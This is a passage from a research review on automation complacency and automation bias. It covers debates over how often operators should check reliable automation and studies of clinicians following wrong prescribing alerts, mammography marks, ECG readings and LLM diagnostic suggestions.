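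It is less clear how far the lumberjack effect applies to experienced operators at work. Jamieson and Skraaning tested it with expert operators in a full nuclear power plant simulator and reported no support for it in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had not tested a failure of the automation, because a valve in the plant did not close but the computerised procedures meant to help the operators kept working. They also pointed out that the study had no measure of routine performance and may have had too few crews to detect a difference. Jamieson and Skraaning remained sceptical in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020).

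The objection about the valve is strong where wrong advice is concerned, because an aid that still works may well help people deal with a broken valve. But Wickens and colleagues concede that their own 18 studies lacked real operators in complex, real-world settings. The icing experiment came closer to testing the question because it gave professional pilots wrong information, but its finding that recommended actions did more harm remains tentative.

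## Whether it can be reasonable not to check

The Berlin students who skipped readings saved a few clicks each time, and until the aid failed it cost them nothing. The experimenters had told them to check, but most people who work with automation have to decide for themselves how often to do so. In 2000 the psychologist Neville Moray and the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that someone who seldom checks reliable automation may be using their attention well, even if they then miss a failure. The argument has five steps:

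1. Attention is limited, so looking at one thing means not looking at another.
2. People should therefore check each source in proportion to how often it goes wrong.
3. Reliable automation seldom goes wrong, so they should seldom check it.
4. Even someone who does this perfectly will miss some failures, because some will happen between checks.
5. A missed failure therefore does not prove complacency. To prove it, one has to show that the person checked less often than they should have.

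Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on how accident investigators use the word, quotes Moray and Inagaki's complaint that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". They thought the system's design might be at fault instead.

### Was attention really too scarce?

*The Sustained Attention Paradox* (2025) argues that perfect sustained attention is theoretically impossible for people. In *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, Sharpe, Horne and Blacker point out that vigilance declines quickly and reliably, and that motivation often can't prevent this decline. They suggest, more tentatively, that biology sets a fixed limit on attention.

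But a limit on attention excuses a missed failure only if the person had reached that limit. In the gauge experiments, people whose automation varied in reliability caught most of its failures, so their other tasks left them enough attention to check. People whose automation had constant reliability missed most failures while doing the same tasks. They may have been saving effort, which would be a better reason not to check during an eight-hour shift than during a half-hour session.

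### How often is often enough?

Engineers can calculate how often someone needs to look at an instrument whose reading changes continuously. By the sampling theorem from communications engineering, an observer can reconstruct a signal by sampling it at more than twice its highest frequency. If a pointer's fastest swing back and forth takes ten seconds, the observer has to look more often than once every five seconds. John Senders used this theorem to predict how often people need to read their instruments.

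The theorem is less useful for a failure that happens once a year with no movement beforehand. The right rate of checking then depends on how long the failure can still be corrected, how serious a miss would be and what else the person could be doing. SKYbrary's *Complacency* (2024), an entry in an online aviation safety reference, notes that an optimal rate is very difficult to define rigorously for people who supervise automation.

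*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes an attempt to calculate the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation where one of several tasks was automated. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, which contradicts the idea that people should check in proportion to how often it fails. A model could produce this result by requiring the operator to catch every failure. If a fault stays visible for ten seconds, catching every one means looking at least every ten seconds, whether faults occur every minute or once a month. If some misses are acceptable, how often to check does depend on reliability.

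When the researchers applied the model to earlier experimental data, people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently overall but improved over time. The researchers considered this inconsistent with complacency, presumably because growing complacency should have made monitoring worse. The improvement is evidence that people did not steadily become more neglectful, but they may still have checked too little throughout.

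A fair standard should also allow for human limits. *Multitasking in Driving as Optimal Adaptation* (2021) describes a computational model of how drivers divide their attention between the road and tasks inside the car. In the model, their behaviour is the best adaptation available to someone who has limited attention and is uncertain about whatever they are not looking at. Such a model can show that a glance away from the road was reasonable, but the result depends on how the modeller weighs finishing a task against the risk of a crash.

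The click-counting experiments used a different standard, which was the set of readings a person needs to be certain of a diagnosis. With this standard, researchers can identify incomplete checking even when the aid is right, instead of inferring it from a miss. But the experiments don't establish whether a complete check was always worth the time and effort.

### What a check is worth

Checking pays when

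*p* × *e* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the automation is wrong, *e* the chance that the check finds the error, *L* the loss avoided by finding it, and *c* the cost of the check. Suppose that an uncaught error wastes 1,000 minutes of work, and that a one-minute check finds 90% of errors:

| Error rate | Expected saving per check | Cost of the check | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
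| 2% | 18 minutes | 1 minute | Yes |
| 0.1% | 0.9 minutes | 1 minute | No |

Checking breaks even at an error rate of 1 in 900, or about 0.11%. The more reliable aid makes about ten errors in 10,000 cases, and someone who never checks loses 10,000 minutes to them. Checking every case takes 10,000 minutes and still misses one error, which loses another 1,000. The person who never checks therefore catches no errors but loses 1,000 fewer minutes overall.

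That result depends on the size of the loss. If an error wastes 10,000 minutes, each check of the more reliable aid saves nine minutes on average. Checking in proportion to how often a source fails ignores the size of the loss. A fire warning deserves more attention than a spelling checker, even if both are wrong equally often.

This calculation does little to justify the Royal Majesty's officers. The grounding cost about $7 million. Suppose that comparing the two receivers took a minute of an officer's time, worth $10, and had a 90% chance of revealing an error in time. The check would have been worth its cost even if only one in 630,000 such checks took place on a ship heading for such a grounding.

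Several things can change the result:

- **Needless overrides.** If checking leads people to reject 1% of correct advice, at a cost of 30 minutes each time, it adds about 0.3 minutes to the cost of each check.
- **Who bears the loss.** Suppose the person who spends the minute bears only 5% of the loss. Even at an error rate of 2%, a check then saves that person just 0.9 minutes, so they have no selfish reason to make it, although their organisation would gain 17 minutes. Accountability shifts some of the loss back to the person, which may be part of why it reduced errors among Skitka's students.
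- **How long the check takes.** If a better display cuts the check to ten seconds, it pays at any error rate above about 0.02%. An operator may be right to skip a check that a designer was wrong to make so slow.

### Knowing how reliable the aid is

People can make this calculation only if they have some idea of the error rate. The students in Skitka's study who had an automated aid underestimated its reliability, so they believed they had more reason to watch the gauges than they really did. They still missed many of the events the aid failed to report, which is hard to explain as a sensible response to high reliability.

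An operator who never checks also has little chance of learning how often the aid errs. Suppose the aid in the example errs at exactly the break-even rate of 1 in 900. If a check finds 90% of errors, the operator will find one error per 1,000 checks on average, and will have about a 5% chance of finding none in 3,000. An operator would therefore need around 3,000 checks without finding an error, or 50 hours of checking, to be reasonably confident that it was safe to stop. The early checks are more useful than the formula implies because they also help the operator estimate the error rate. An organisation can estimate it much faster by testing the aid or pooling many operators' results, but it has to repeat the work when the software or the conditions change.

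An aid's error rate can also vary widely between cases. Suppose an aid is wrong in 0.1% of cases overall, but 80% of its errors fall among the 5% of cases that are unusual. Its error rate in those cases is 1.6%, so each check saves about 14 minutes on average, compared with about 11 seconds in ordinary cases. If operators can tell which cases are unusual, they should check those and leave the rest. On the Royal Majesty, the letters DR on the receiver marked an unusual case.

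### Fewer errors, but a larger share missed

As an aid improves, people may catch a smaller share of its errors while fewer errors get through overall. If *p* is the error rate and *C* the catch rate, uncaught errors occur in a share *p*(1 − *C*) of all cases, assuming that a person could have corrected every error. For example:

| Per 1,000 cases | Aid wrong 10% of the time | Aid wrong 1% of the time |
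|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 10 |
| Caught | 80 | 2 |
| Let through | 20 (2% of cases) | 8 (0.8% of cases) |

The better aid makes 10 errors instead of 100, so the number missed falls from 20 to 8 even though the share missed rises from 20% to 80%. If people stopped checking the better aid, they would still miss only 10 errors. The catch rate alone would make the change look very harmful, because it falls from 80% to 20%.

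The catch rate still matters in case the aid deteriorates. If the better aid began to err 10% of the time and people still caught only a fifth of its errors, 80 in every 1,000 cases would go wrong. The improvement also has to be large enough to make up for the lost vigilance. If the new aid erred 3% of the time and people caught a fifth of its errors, 24 in every 1,000 cases would go wrong, more than with the original aid. Fewer errors can also do more harm if those that remain are more serious than those that disappeared.

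### The charge that complacency is only a label

Moray and Inagaki objected to inferring that operators are complacent without a proper standard for how much they should monitor. The safety researchers Sidney Dekker, David Woods and Erik Hollnagel questioned whether concepts such as complacency were scientific. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used complacency as their main example of a folk model, an everyday idea that researchers treat as a scientific explanation. They argued that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking a problem into things researchers can measure, that no evidence can prove them wrong, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover.

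SKYbrary lists definitions that support the complaint about labels. They equate complacency with overconfidence, self-satisfaction, a "low index of suspicion" and several other things. Looking for self-satisfaction in an air traffic controller's behaviour is no more convincing than looking for complacency, and neither word explains how vigilance lapsed.

The word "complacency" is also used broadly. The Nautical Institute's *Complacency at work* (2013) attributes to complacency many accidents that investigators used to blame on causes such as unsafe speed, poor maintenance or the lack of a dedicated lookout. Aerossurance reports that Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of the track worker accidents and incidents it examined from 2005 onwards. In a near miss outside Doncaster in 2015, a team walked back from work along a line that was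 open to trains because they had done so earlier that day without incident. The whole team agreed that complacency was a factor, but their reason for taking the risk already explains what they did, so the word adds little.

Hindsight makes it easy to call someone complacent. Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, warned that investigators can easily look back on events as outsiders, see an outcome that now seems inevitable, and point out where people went wrong. After an accident, everyone knows which reading mattered, but a failure to act on it doesn't show that the person on duty checked too seldom. They may have looked at the reading and found the signal too faint, or wanted more evidence before acting.

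Dekker and Hollnagel proposed that researchers study how people perform instead of inferring their states of mind. In *The ironies of human factors*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) criticise a broader habit of viewing people as parts of a work system, and trace it to the mechanical thinking of Newton and the 18th-century philosopher Julien Offray de La Mettrie. People can fall into this habit if they read a catch rate as a fixed property of the operator, like the sensitivity of a smoke detector. The rate also depends on the display, the workload and the automation's reliability.

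In a 2008 reply, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended three related concepts: situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on), mental workload and trust in automation. They pointed to many experiments that measured these concepts through behaviour, physiology and people's own reports. They argued that the three are distinct from performance and that evidence can disprove claims about them.

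A defence of trust does not automatically apply to complacency, but the experiments on complacency provide evidence against part of the criticism. The gauge experiment tested a prediction about constant and variable reliability that could have proved false, and the prediction did not hold when watching the gauges was the only task. The critics have a stronger case against using complacency as an explanation, because if missed failures are the only evidence that people were complacent, complacency cannot explain why they missed them.

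### Which uses of the word survive

Researchers can still use "complacency" to name a measured effect, such as people detecting fewer failures when automation's reliability is constant than when it varies. The word also fits monitoring that falls short of a standard set in advance, such as the Royal Majesty's company rule on position checks, as long as someone measures the monitoring itself. A company's rule may require too much or too little checking, but it existed before the accident.

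The critics' objections do rule out diagnosing complacency from an accident alone, or treating it as a weakness of character. *Misconceptions of human factors concepts* (2019) gives the example of a safety poster that urges employees to "overcome complacency", which treats it as something encouragement could cure. A human-factors specialist would look at the design of the task instead.

In a 2012 paper that Aerossurance discusses, Gemma Innes-Jones suggested replacing the word "complacency" with questions about whether the person failed to see the risk or saw it and accepted it. An investigator still has to infer the answer from what the person did and said. But the distinction is useful because someone who failed to see a risk needs better information, while someone who accepted it may have had good reason to.

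### Missed, but nobody's fault

Whether an intervention was needed depends on what a competent person could have corrected at the time. Blame also depends on what people had reason to do beforehand.

Suppose that thorough tests have shown an aid to be wrong once in 1,000 cases. A check takes a minute, nobody knows of a quicker one, and an error wastes 1,000 minutes of work. The employer works out that routine checks would save no time overall and doesn't require them. One day the aid is wrong and the operator follows it. A one-minute check would have found the error, so nobody made an intervention that was needed, yet the operator, the employer and the designer all acted reasonably.

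With a loss of 10,000 minutes, someone should have checked. The operator might be at fault for not checking, or the employer for leaving no time to check.

A miss should count in the catch rate even if no one was to blame, because the automation's error still went uncorrected. An organisation that left out the misses it considered reasonable could raise its catch rate just by deciding that fewer checks were worth making.

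## Clinicians and wrong computer prompts

When a decision aid is wrong, clinicians make some errors because of it (*caused errors*) and others that they would have made without it (*uncorrected errors*).

Medical researchers can often estimate the number of each by showing clinicians the same cases with and without the computer's output. They have done this with alerts in prescribing software, marks on X-ray films and printed readings of electrocardiograms (ECGs), all of which clinicians used long before language models were available.

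### Missing and false alerts in prescribing

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants missed 49.1% of errors without alerts and 77.8% with wrong alerts, a rise of 28.7 percentage points. The participants were 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each worked through nine invented cases, entering a list of three or eight medicines for each case into a simulated prescribing system. One medicine in every case was unsafe for that patient, and a pharmacist rated most of these errors as serious and one as potentially lethal.

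In three of the cases, the students knew they had no alerts. In another three, the software flagged the unsafe medicine. In the other three, it failed to flag the unsafe medicine and raised a false alert about a safe one. The system's drug reference always contained the correct answer, and the experimenters told the students to rely on the reference if it conflicted with an alert.

| Alerts | Missed the prescribing error | Withheld a safe medicine |
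|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The cases were short, short with an interruption, or long. Wrong alerts raised the share of missed errors by 33.3, 24.5 and 26.7 percentage points respectively. Students obeyed between 59.5% and 69.2% of the false alerts. Without an alert, the rate at which they withheld safe medicines was 51.7 to 65.8 percentage points lower.

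With wrong alerts, students missed the unsafe medicine in 277 of 356 cases. At the unaided rate they would have missed it in about 175, so the alerts caused roughly 102 of the misses, or 37%. The other 63% were errors that students would have made anyway and that the alerts did not correct. With false alerts, students withheld the safe medicine 229 times. Without an alert they would have done so only about 26 times, so the alerts caused nearly nine-tenths of those errors. These are net figures, so if wrong alerts also made some students more careful, they caused more errors than the subtraction shows.

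The 28.7 points are harder to interpret because every case with a missing alert also had a false one. Each case contained exactly one prescribing error, so a student who had just removed a medicine because of a false alert may have thought the problem was solved. An aid that only failed to give an alert might do less harm.

Correct alerts reduced missed errors by 40.8 percentage points, more than wrong alerts increased them. If students still relied on the software to the same degree, it would have to fail on about 59% of unsafe prescriptions before it caused more missed errors than it prevented. The icing aid and Skitka's flight aid reached that point at error rates of 17% to 20%. The prescribing software could fail more often before reaching it largely because the students missed half of the unsafe medicines on their own. More experienced doctors would presumably miss fewer, so the alerts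 would help them less.

Reduced checking is part of the explanation. Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi found that people with alerts spent a smaller share of their time checking whether prescriptions were safe, and that this was associated with more errors when the alerts were wrong. But looking up drug information did not always prevent errors. In the cases with an interruption, the interruption appeared while the student was viewing drug information. When the alerts were wrong, 116 of the 120 students triggered it, so they had opened the reference at least once, yet 60% of those 116 still withheld the safe medicine. Some may have read about a different drug, although the alert linked directly to the right entry.

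Students also overrode a correct alert in 28 cases, often reasoning that the patient needed the medicine or was already taking it. In a log of overrides, these cases would look much like those in which students rightly overrode a false alert.

### Cancers without a mark

In breast screening, film readers examine mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide which women to recall for further tests. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas that a reader might overlook. In a British trial, 50 readers judged the same 180 sets of films with and without CAD, and it made no significant difference to their average accuracy. But the software missed only about 16 of the cancers, too few to show what readers do when it misses one.

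Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, assembled a harder set of 60 cases. Thirty were cancers. The software had marked ten of these correctly, marked eleven only in the wrong place and left nine unmarked. Twenty readers from the trial judged the films with the marks and recalled 52% of the cancers. To find out whether the films were simply difficult, the researchers gave them to 19 other readers without the marks, and they recalled 68%.

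| Films | Correct decisions with marks | Correct decisions without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, unmarked | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, with false marks | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, unmarked | 94% | 88% |

Film readers who used the software missed 79% of the cancers it failed to mark, while readers without it missed 54% of those cancers. If the two groups were comparable, the software caused about a third of the misses among readers who used it. Its false marks on healthy films did not lead to more needless recalls.

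However, the readers with the software recalled fewer women in every row of the table, including those whose cancers it had marked correctly. They may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. The researchers could not assign readers to the groups at random, and 12 of the 20 aided readers were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 unaided ones. A rough signal-detection estimate is that if the aided readers had only demanded stronger evidence before recalling anyone, to the degree that fits the other four rows, they would have caught about 33% of the unmarked cancers, but they caught 21%. General reluctance could therefore account for about half of the fall from 46%, and the missing marks seem to have had a separate effect. The software may also have caused the reluctance, if readers were relying on it for part of the search.

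Some of these cancers should not count as missed interventions. Six experienced readers re-examined the films knowing where each cancer was, and the researchers concluded from their answers that six of the 30 cancers were probably impossible to see. With those six cancers excluded, readers caught 33% of the unmarked cancers with the software and 54% without it. The gap hardly shrinks, but it is now based on only five unmarked cancers.

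The readers had little idea that the software was doing so badly. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as it had in the trial. Five found its marks more useful than before, because there were fewer distracting ones.

Their reliance was sensible in one respect, because the software typically put about two marks on every case, so a film with none was probably healthy. In the trial's sets of films, between roughly one in twelve and one in four of the unmarked cases were cancers. In the new set the proportion was one in three, and nobody had told the readers. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that some readers searched unmarked films less thoroughly, while others noticed an abnormality but assumed it was harmless because the software hadn't marked it. The makers had designed the software only to draw attention to areas, not to judge them.

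### The same readers with and without marks

The original trial offers a fairer comparison because each reader saw every film under both conditions, at least a week apart. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, examined the trial's paper forms, on which readers had drawn the areas they found suspicious. They focused on 45 cancers that at least one reader had failed to recall. The software had correctly marked 48 of the 82 cancerous areas in these cases.

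With the software, readers were 2.0 percentage points more likely to judge a correctly marked cancerous area suspicious, and 3.7 points less likely to judge an unmarked or wrongly marked one suspicious. The two effects nearly cancelled out, leaving a change of −0.4 points that was not statistically significant, so neither the benefit nor the harm was visible in the trial's average result.

The fall of 3.7 points is far smaller than the 25-point fall in the 2004 experiment. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the later analysis counted areas instead of patients and its films were easier. But the smaller figure comes from the better design, so quoting the fall from 46% to 21% as the effect of a missing mark probably overstates that effect.

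The reanalysis also found that readers were 4.9 points more likely to judge a harmless area suspicious if the software had marked it, an effect that had not shown up in 2004. All of these films came from women with cancer, so the result does not show that false marks cause healthy women to be recalled.

In about 13.5% of the recalls in these cases, the reader recalled a woman who had cancer, but because of a different area on the film. The catch rate includes these recalls, so it overstates how often readers recognised the cancers that the software had missed. There were 196 such recalls both with and without the software, so they do not explain its effects.

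### Wrong readings of electrocardiograms

ECG machines commonly print a suggested diagnosis with the tracing. Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019), in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, summarise a randomised trial by Tsai and colleagues in which hospital residents read ECGs with and without these suggestions. Correct suggestions raised the share of correct readings from 53% to 68%, while wrong ones lowered it from 57% to 48%. Residents therefore misread 52% of ECGs when given a wrong suggestion, but they would have misread 43% without it, so the computer caused only about one in six of these errors.

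*The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017) found that correct computer suggestions made ECG readers more accurate and wrong ones made them substantially less accurate. The readers' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy, so asking them to recheck the readings they felt unsure about would have missed many errors.

A wrong computer interpretation can change the treatment doctors choose without changing how they read the test. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), 105 residents read one ECG and chose what to do for the patient. Some of them saw a printout that wrongly reported acute ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. The wrong report made no significant difference to how they read the ECG, but 30% of those who saw it recommended a procedure to restore blood flow, compared with 10% of the others.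 Among residents who had themselves diagnosed ischaemia, 54% of those who saw the wrong report recommended the procedure, compared with 25% of those who didn't. The report may have made these residents surer of a diagnosis they already favoured.

Lindow and colleagues collected 988 ECGs from ordinary practice in Swedish primary care on which the computer had diagnosed atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, two abnormal heart rhythms. Specialists reread them all and found the diagnosis wrong in 89. The patient's doctor had recorded an interpretation in 77 of these cases, correcting the computer in 41 and accepting its error in 36. Twelve patients received blood-thinning drugs they did not need.

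That is a catch rate of 53%, and few studies can offer one from real care. It covers only false diagnoses, because the specialists did not reread ECGs on which the computer had missed an abnormal rhythm. The study also did not measure how doctors read the ECGs without the computer. Several of the tracings were hard to read, and some doctors might have diagnosed atrial fibrillation on their own, so we can't tell how many of the 36 accepted errors the computer caused and how many the doctors would have made anyway.

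Hospital doctors did better in Bogun, Anh and colleagues' *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (2004), where the doctors who had ordered the ECGs left 24% of the computer's wrong diagnoses uncorrected. A cardiologist corrected all nine cases in which the Swedish doctors asked for help, which suggests that skill in reading ECGs explains much of the difference.

Hospitals can count doctors' corrections to computer ECG readings far more easily than they can reread the tracings to check them. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* reports that doctors changed about 30% of 159,630 computer readings. Doctors with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7%, and those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%. These are override rates, so they don't show whether the changes were correct. The more experienced doctors may have caught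 more errors or may have rewritten more readings that were already acceptable.

### A pooled estimate

In *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, Goddard (2012) searched for studies of people using decision aids and found 74 that met her criteria. Only four healthcare studies were similar enough to combine. In these, clinicians made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases with wrong advice (54%), compared with 172 of 407 cases in the control groups (42%). The pooled estimate was a 26% higher risk of a wrong decision (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%).

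This increase is relative; the absolute difference is 12 percentage points, and about four-fifths of the wrong decisions would have happened without the wrong advice. One of the four studies, by Hillson and colleagues, shows how misleading the error rate with wrong advice can be by itself. Doctors given a wrong ECG report made the corresponding error in 55 of 63 cases (87%), but without the report they still made it in 40 of 57 (70%).

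The 26% rests on narrow evidence, since three of the four studies concerned ECGs. In the fourth, nurses checked drug infusions against either computer-generated or handwritten orders, so the control group had a different document rather than no advice. Leaving that study out barely changes the result. A bigger problem is that the interval understates the uncertainty, because the calculation treated every decision as independent. One study got its 360 readings from 30 physicians, and the 105 residents in the ischaemia study appear as 210 decisions, apparently because the analysis counted each resident's diagnosis and treatment separately.

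### Right answers changed to wrong ones

Researchers can identify errors caused by the advice more directly by asking clinicians for an answer before and after they see it. In four studies that Goddard reviewed, clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of consultations. In the study with the 6% figure, they also changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one in 12% of consultations.

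We cannot infer from the 6% to 11% how often people give in to wrong advice, because most of the studies did not report how often the advice was wrong. Goddard controlled this in an experiment with 26 British general practitioners (GPs), who each wrote prescriptions for 20 invented patients. The advice was right in 70% of cases. The GPs' accuracy rose from 50.4% before the advice to 58.3% after it. They changed 68 prescriptions from wrong to right and 27 from right to wrong.

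Those 27 changes look rare or common depending on the denominator:

- They make up 5.2% of all 520 cases.
- They make up 17.3% of the 156 cases with wrong advice.
- If about half of the first answers in those 156 cases were right, as they were overall, the GPs abandoned about a third of the right answers that wrong advice put at risk.

The first figure best describes the effect on patients as a group, and the last best describes how vulnerable a correct judgement is to wrong advice. Only 26 of the more than 3,000 GPs invited completed the study, so these rates may not be typical. On average, GPs were less confident in the answers they later changed.

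### Why one task is enough

Parasuraman's participants caught nearly every failure when they only had to watch the gauges. Results like that led many human-factors researchers to believe that automation bias occurs only when people have several tasks at once. Yet the students writing prescriptions and the residents reading ECGs had one task each. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) compared the two bodies of research and suggested that automation bias depends on the mental load of verifying the automation. That load can come from several simultaneous tasks or from a single task that is hard to check.

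Checking a prescription takes more work than checking that a gauge's pointer is in its normal range, because the clinician has to compare each medicine with the patient's conditions, allergies, test results and other medicines. The short prescribing cases contained six such pieces of information, which form 15 possible pairs, and the long ones contained 17, which form 136. The simplest way to check a computer's suggestion about an ECG is to read the tracing oneself, so a doctor who verifies every suggestion saves little work by having them.

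The prescribing experiment does not clearly support this. Wrong alerts raised missed errors by 26.7 points in the long cases and 33.3 in the short ones, although the heavier load of the long cases should have made the bias worse. The researchers point out that students without alerts did about equally badly on both, so the long cases may not have been much harder. Interruptions made no significant difference, perhaps because students could see from the half-finished orders on the screen where they had stopped.

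Lack of skill is another possible explanation. People watching the gauges could do the job almost perfectly alone, so they had little to learn from the software. The students missed half of the prescribing errors unaided, and the residents misread more than 40% of the ECGs. Someone who is unsure of the answer has reason to give weight to an aid that is usually right, even with plenty of time and no other work. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving clinicians cases they reliably solve unaided and varying only how long it takes to check the computer's advice.

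## Clinicians and wrong advice from AI

Prescribing alerts and ECG printouts came from software built for narrow tasks. Newer medical AI learns from large collections of images or text and can suggest a diagnosis for a whole case. Systems built on large language models (LLMs), such as ChatGPT, can also write a fluent argument for the diagnosis. Experiments since 2023 have tested how well clinicians catch these systems' errors, and the loss of accuracy has ranged from a few percentage points to a collapse.

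### Twelve wrong suggestions

Radiologists grade mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, where 1 and 2 mean benign and 4 and 5 mean suspected cancer. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with a suggested category beside each one. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct so that the system would seem credible, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

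Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience:

| Readers | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups did almost equally well, so a hospital that checked its readers' accuracy only while the AI was working properly could not have told which readers would manage without it.

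The table overstates how many errors the wrong advice caused. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the table compares wrong advice with right advice and doesn't show how readers did without any. If inexperienced readers would have graded 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, right suggestions would have raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones would have lowered it by 40, although the gap between the two columns is 60.

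The experiment's high error rate inflates the total harm. With 30% of suggestions wrong, inexperienced readers would be right about 62% of the time overall, but with 2% wrong they would be right about 78% of the time. The high error rate may also have made readers warier than they would be with a product that seldom fails, in which case the experiment understates how often they would follow a rare error. The simulation adds uncertainty because a real system might fail on different mammograms, where its mistakes could be easier or harder to spot.

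### Comparing readers with and without the AI

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, recorded participants' initial answers before showing them any AI advice. In 2021, 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones looked for fractures and other abnormalities in X-rays of hands and arms. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, followed by its verdict with a percentage confidence. The AI was a real system that had done well in laboratory tests, but it was right on only 12 of the study's 21 examinations.

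| | Accuracy before the AI | Accuracy after the AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, all participants | 49.2% | 62.6% | +13.4 points |
| AI wrong, all participants | 62.3% | 57.5% | −4.8 points |
| AI wrong, students | 59.0% | 49.4% | −9.6 points |
| AI wrong, qualified radiographers | 68.6% | 64.3% | −4.3 points |

Rainey and colleagues report the gain as statistically significant, but not the loss. Both changes are rough estimates because the first answers concerned single images, while the final ones concerned whole examinations of two or more images. Seeing every image should improve accuracy, so the AI may have contributed less to the gain and more to the loss than the table suggests. Many participants also viewed the X-rays on their phones.

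Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's may have protected people from wrong advice. A radiographer who has already said "no fracture" has their own answer to defend, while Dratsch's readers saw the AI's suggestion from the start.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers rated 20 brain scans with and without AI. The AI's false marks had a much larger effect on inexperienced readers than on the others. Of the scans the AI falsely marked, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without AI but only 23.3% with it. The figure fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from just 30 readings.

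Clinicians can also miss a cancer because an AI fails to flag it. Sánchez describes a 2026 eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. By those figures, the missing prompts caused roughly half of the aided readers' misses, compared with about a third in the 2004 experiment with older detection software. Taib's set contained far more AI errors than a clinic would see, and ten readers are too few for a precise estimate.

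*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes an experiment in which thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to each consultation and updated a list of likely diagnoses, but doctors could see the list in only some of them. The researchers used the other consultations as a baseline to check how often doctors made the same mistake as the AI without having seen its suggestion.

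When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it submitted a matching diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations, and doctors who could not see it did so in 38.8%. Taken at face value, these rates imply that about seven in ten of the matching errors would have happened anyway. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.09), and the results are compatible with anything from no effect to a large one. But studies that count every match with a wrong suggestion as deference to the AI may overstate it, because a case that misleads a language model may well mislead a doctor too.

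### Physicians trained to question AI

If clinicians follow wrong advice because they don't know how language models fail, teaching them should help. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2026) was a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

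Each physician had 75 minutes to work through six written cases, with ordinary reference sources and optional recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the physicians could see the unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three assessors, who did not know which group a physician was in, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

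Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received recommendations with the planted errors scored 73.3%. The gap was 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. Physicians' first-choice diagnoses were correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% of cases in the other group.

These averages cover all six cases. If the errors did no harm in the three unaltered cases, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The rest could not have been misled by its recommendations, so the loss among those who consulted it may have been nearer 40 points.

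The trial shows that these physicians were still susceptible to wrong advice after 20 hours of training. As Sánchez points out, it can't show whether the training helped, because it had no untrained group. It also had no group without ChatGPT, so part of the 14-point difference may be due to correct advice helping the other physicians.

### Nudges and explanations

The same group's next trial tests whether a nudge, which changes how a choice is presented but leaves people free to choose, works better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, is a trial of physicians using ChatGPT-5.1, planned for 50 participants from January 2026. The nudge combines an anchor for the model's baseline accuracy with a colour-coded signal of confidence in each case. The registry entry lists the trial as recruiting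 and contains no results.

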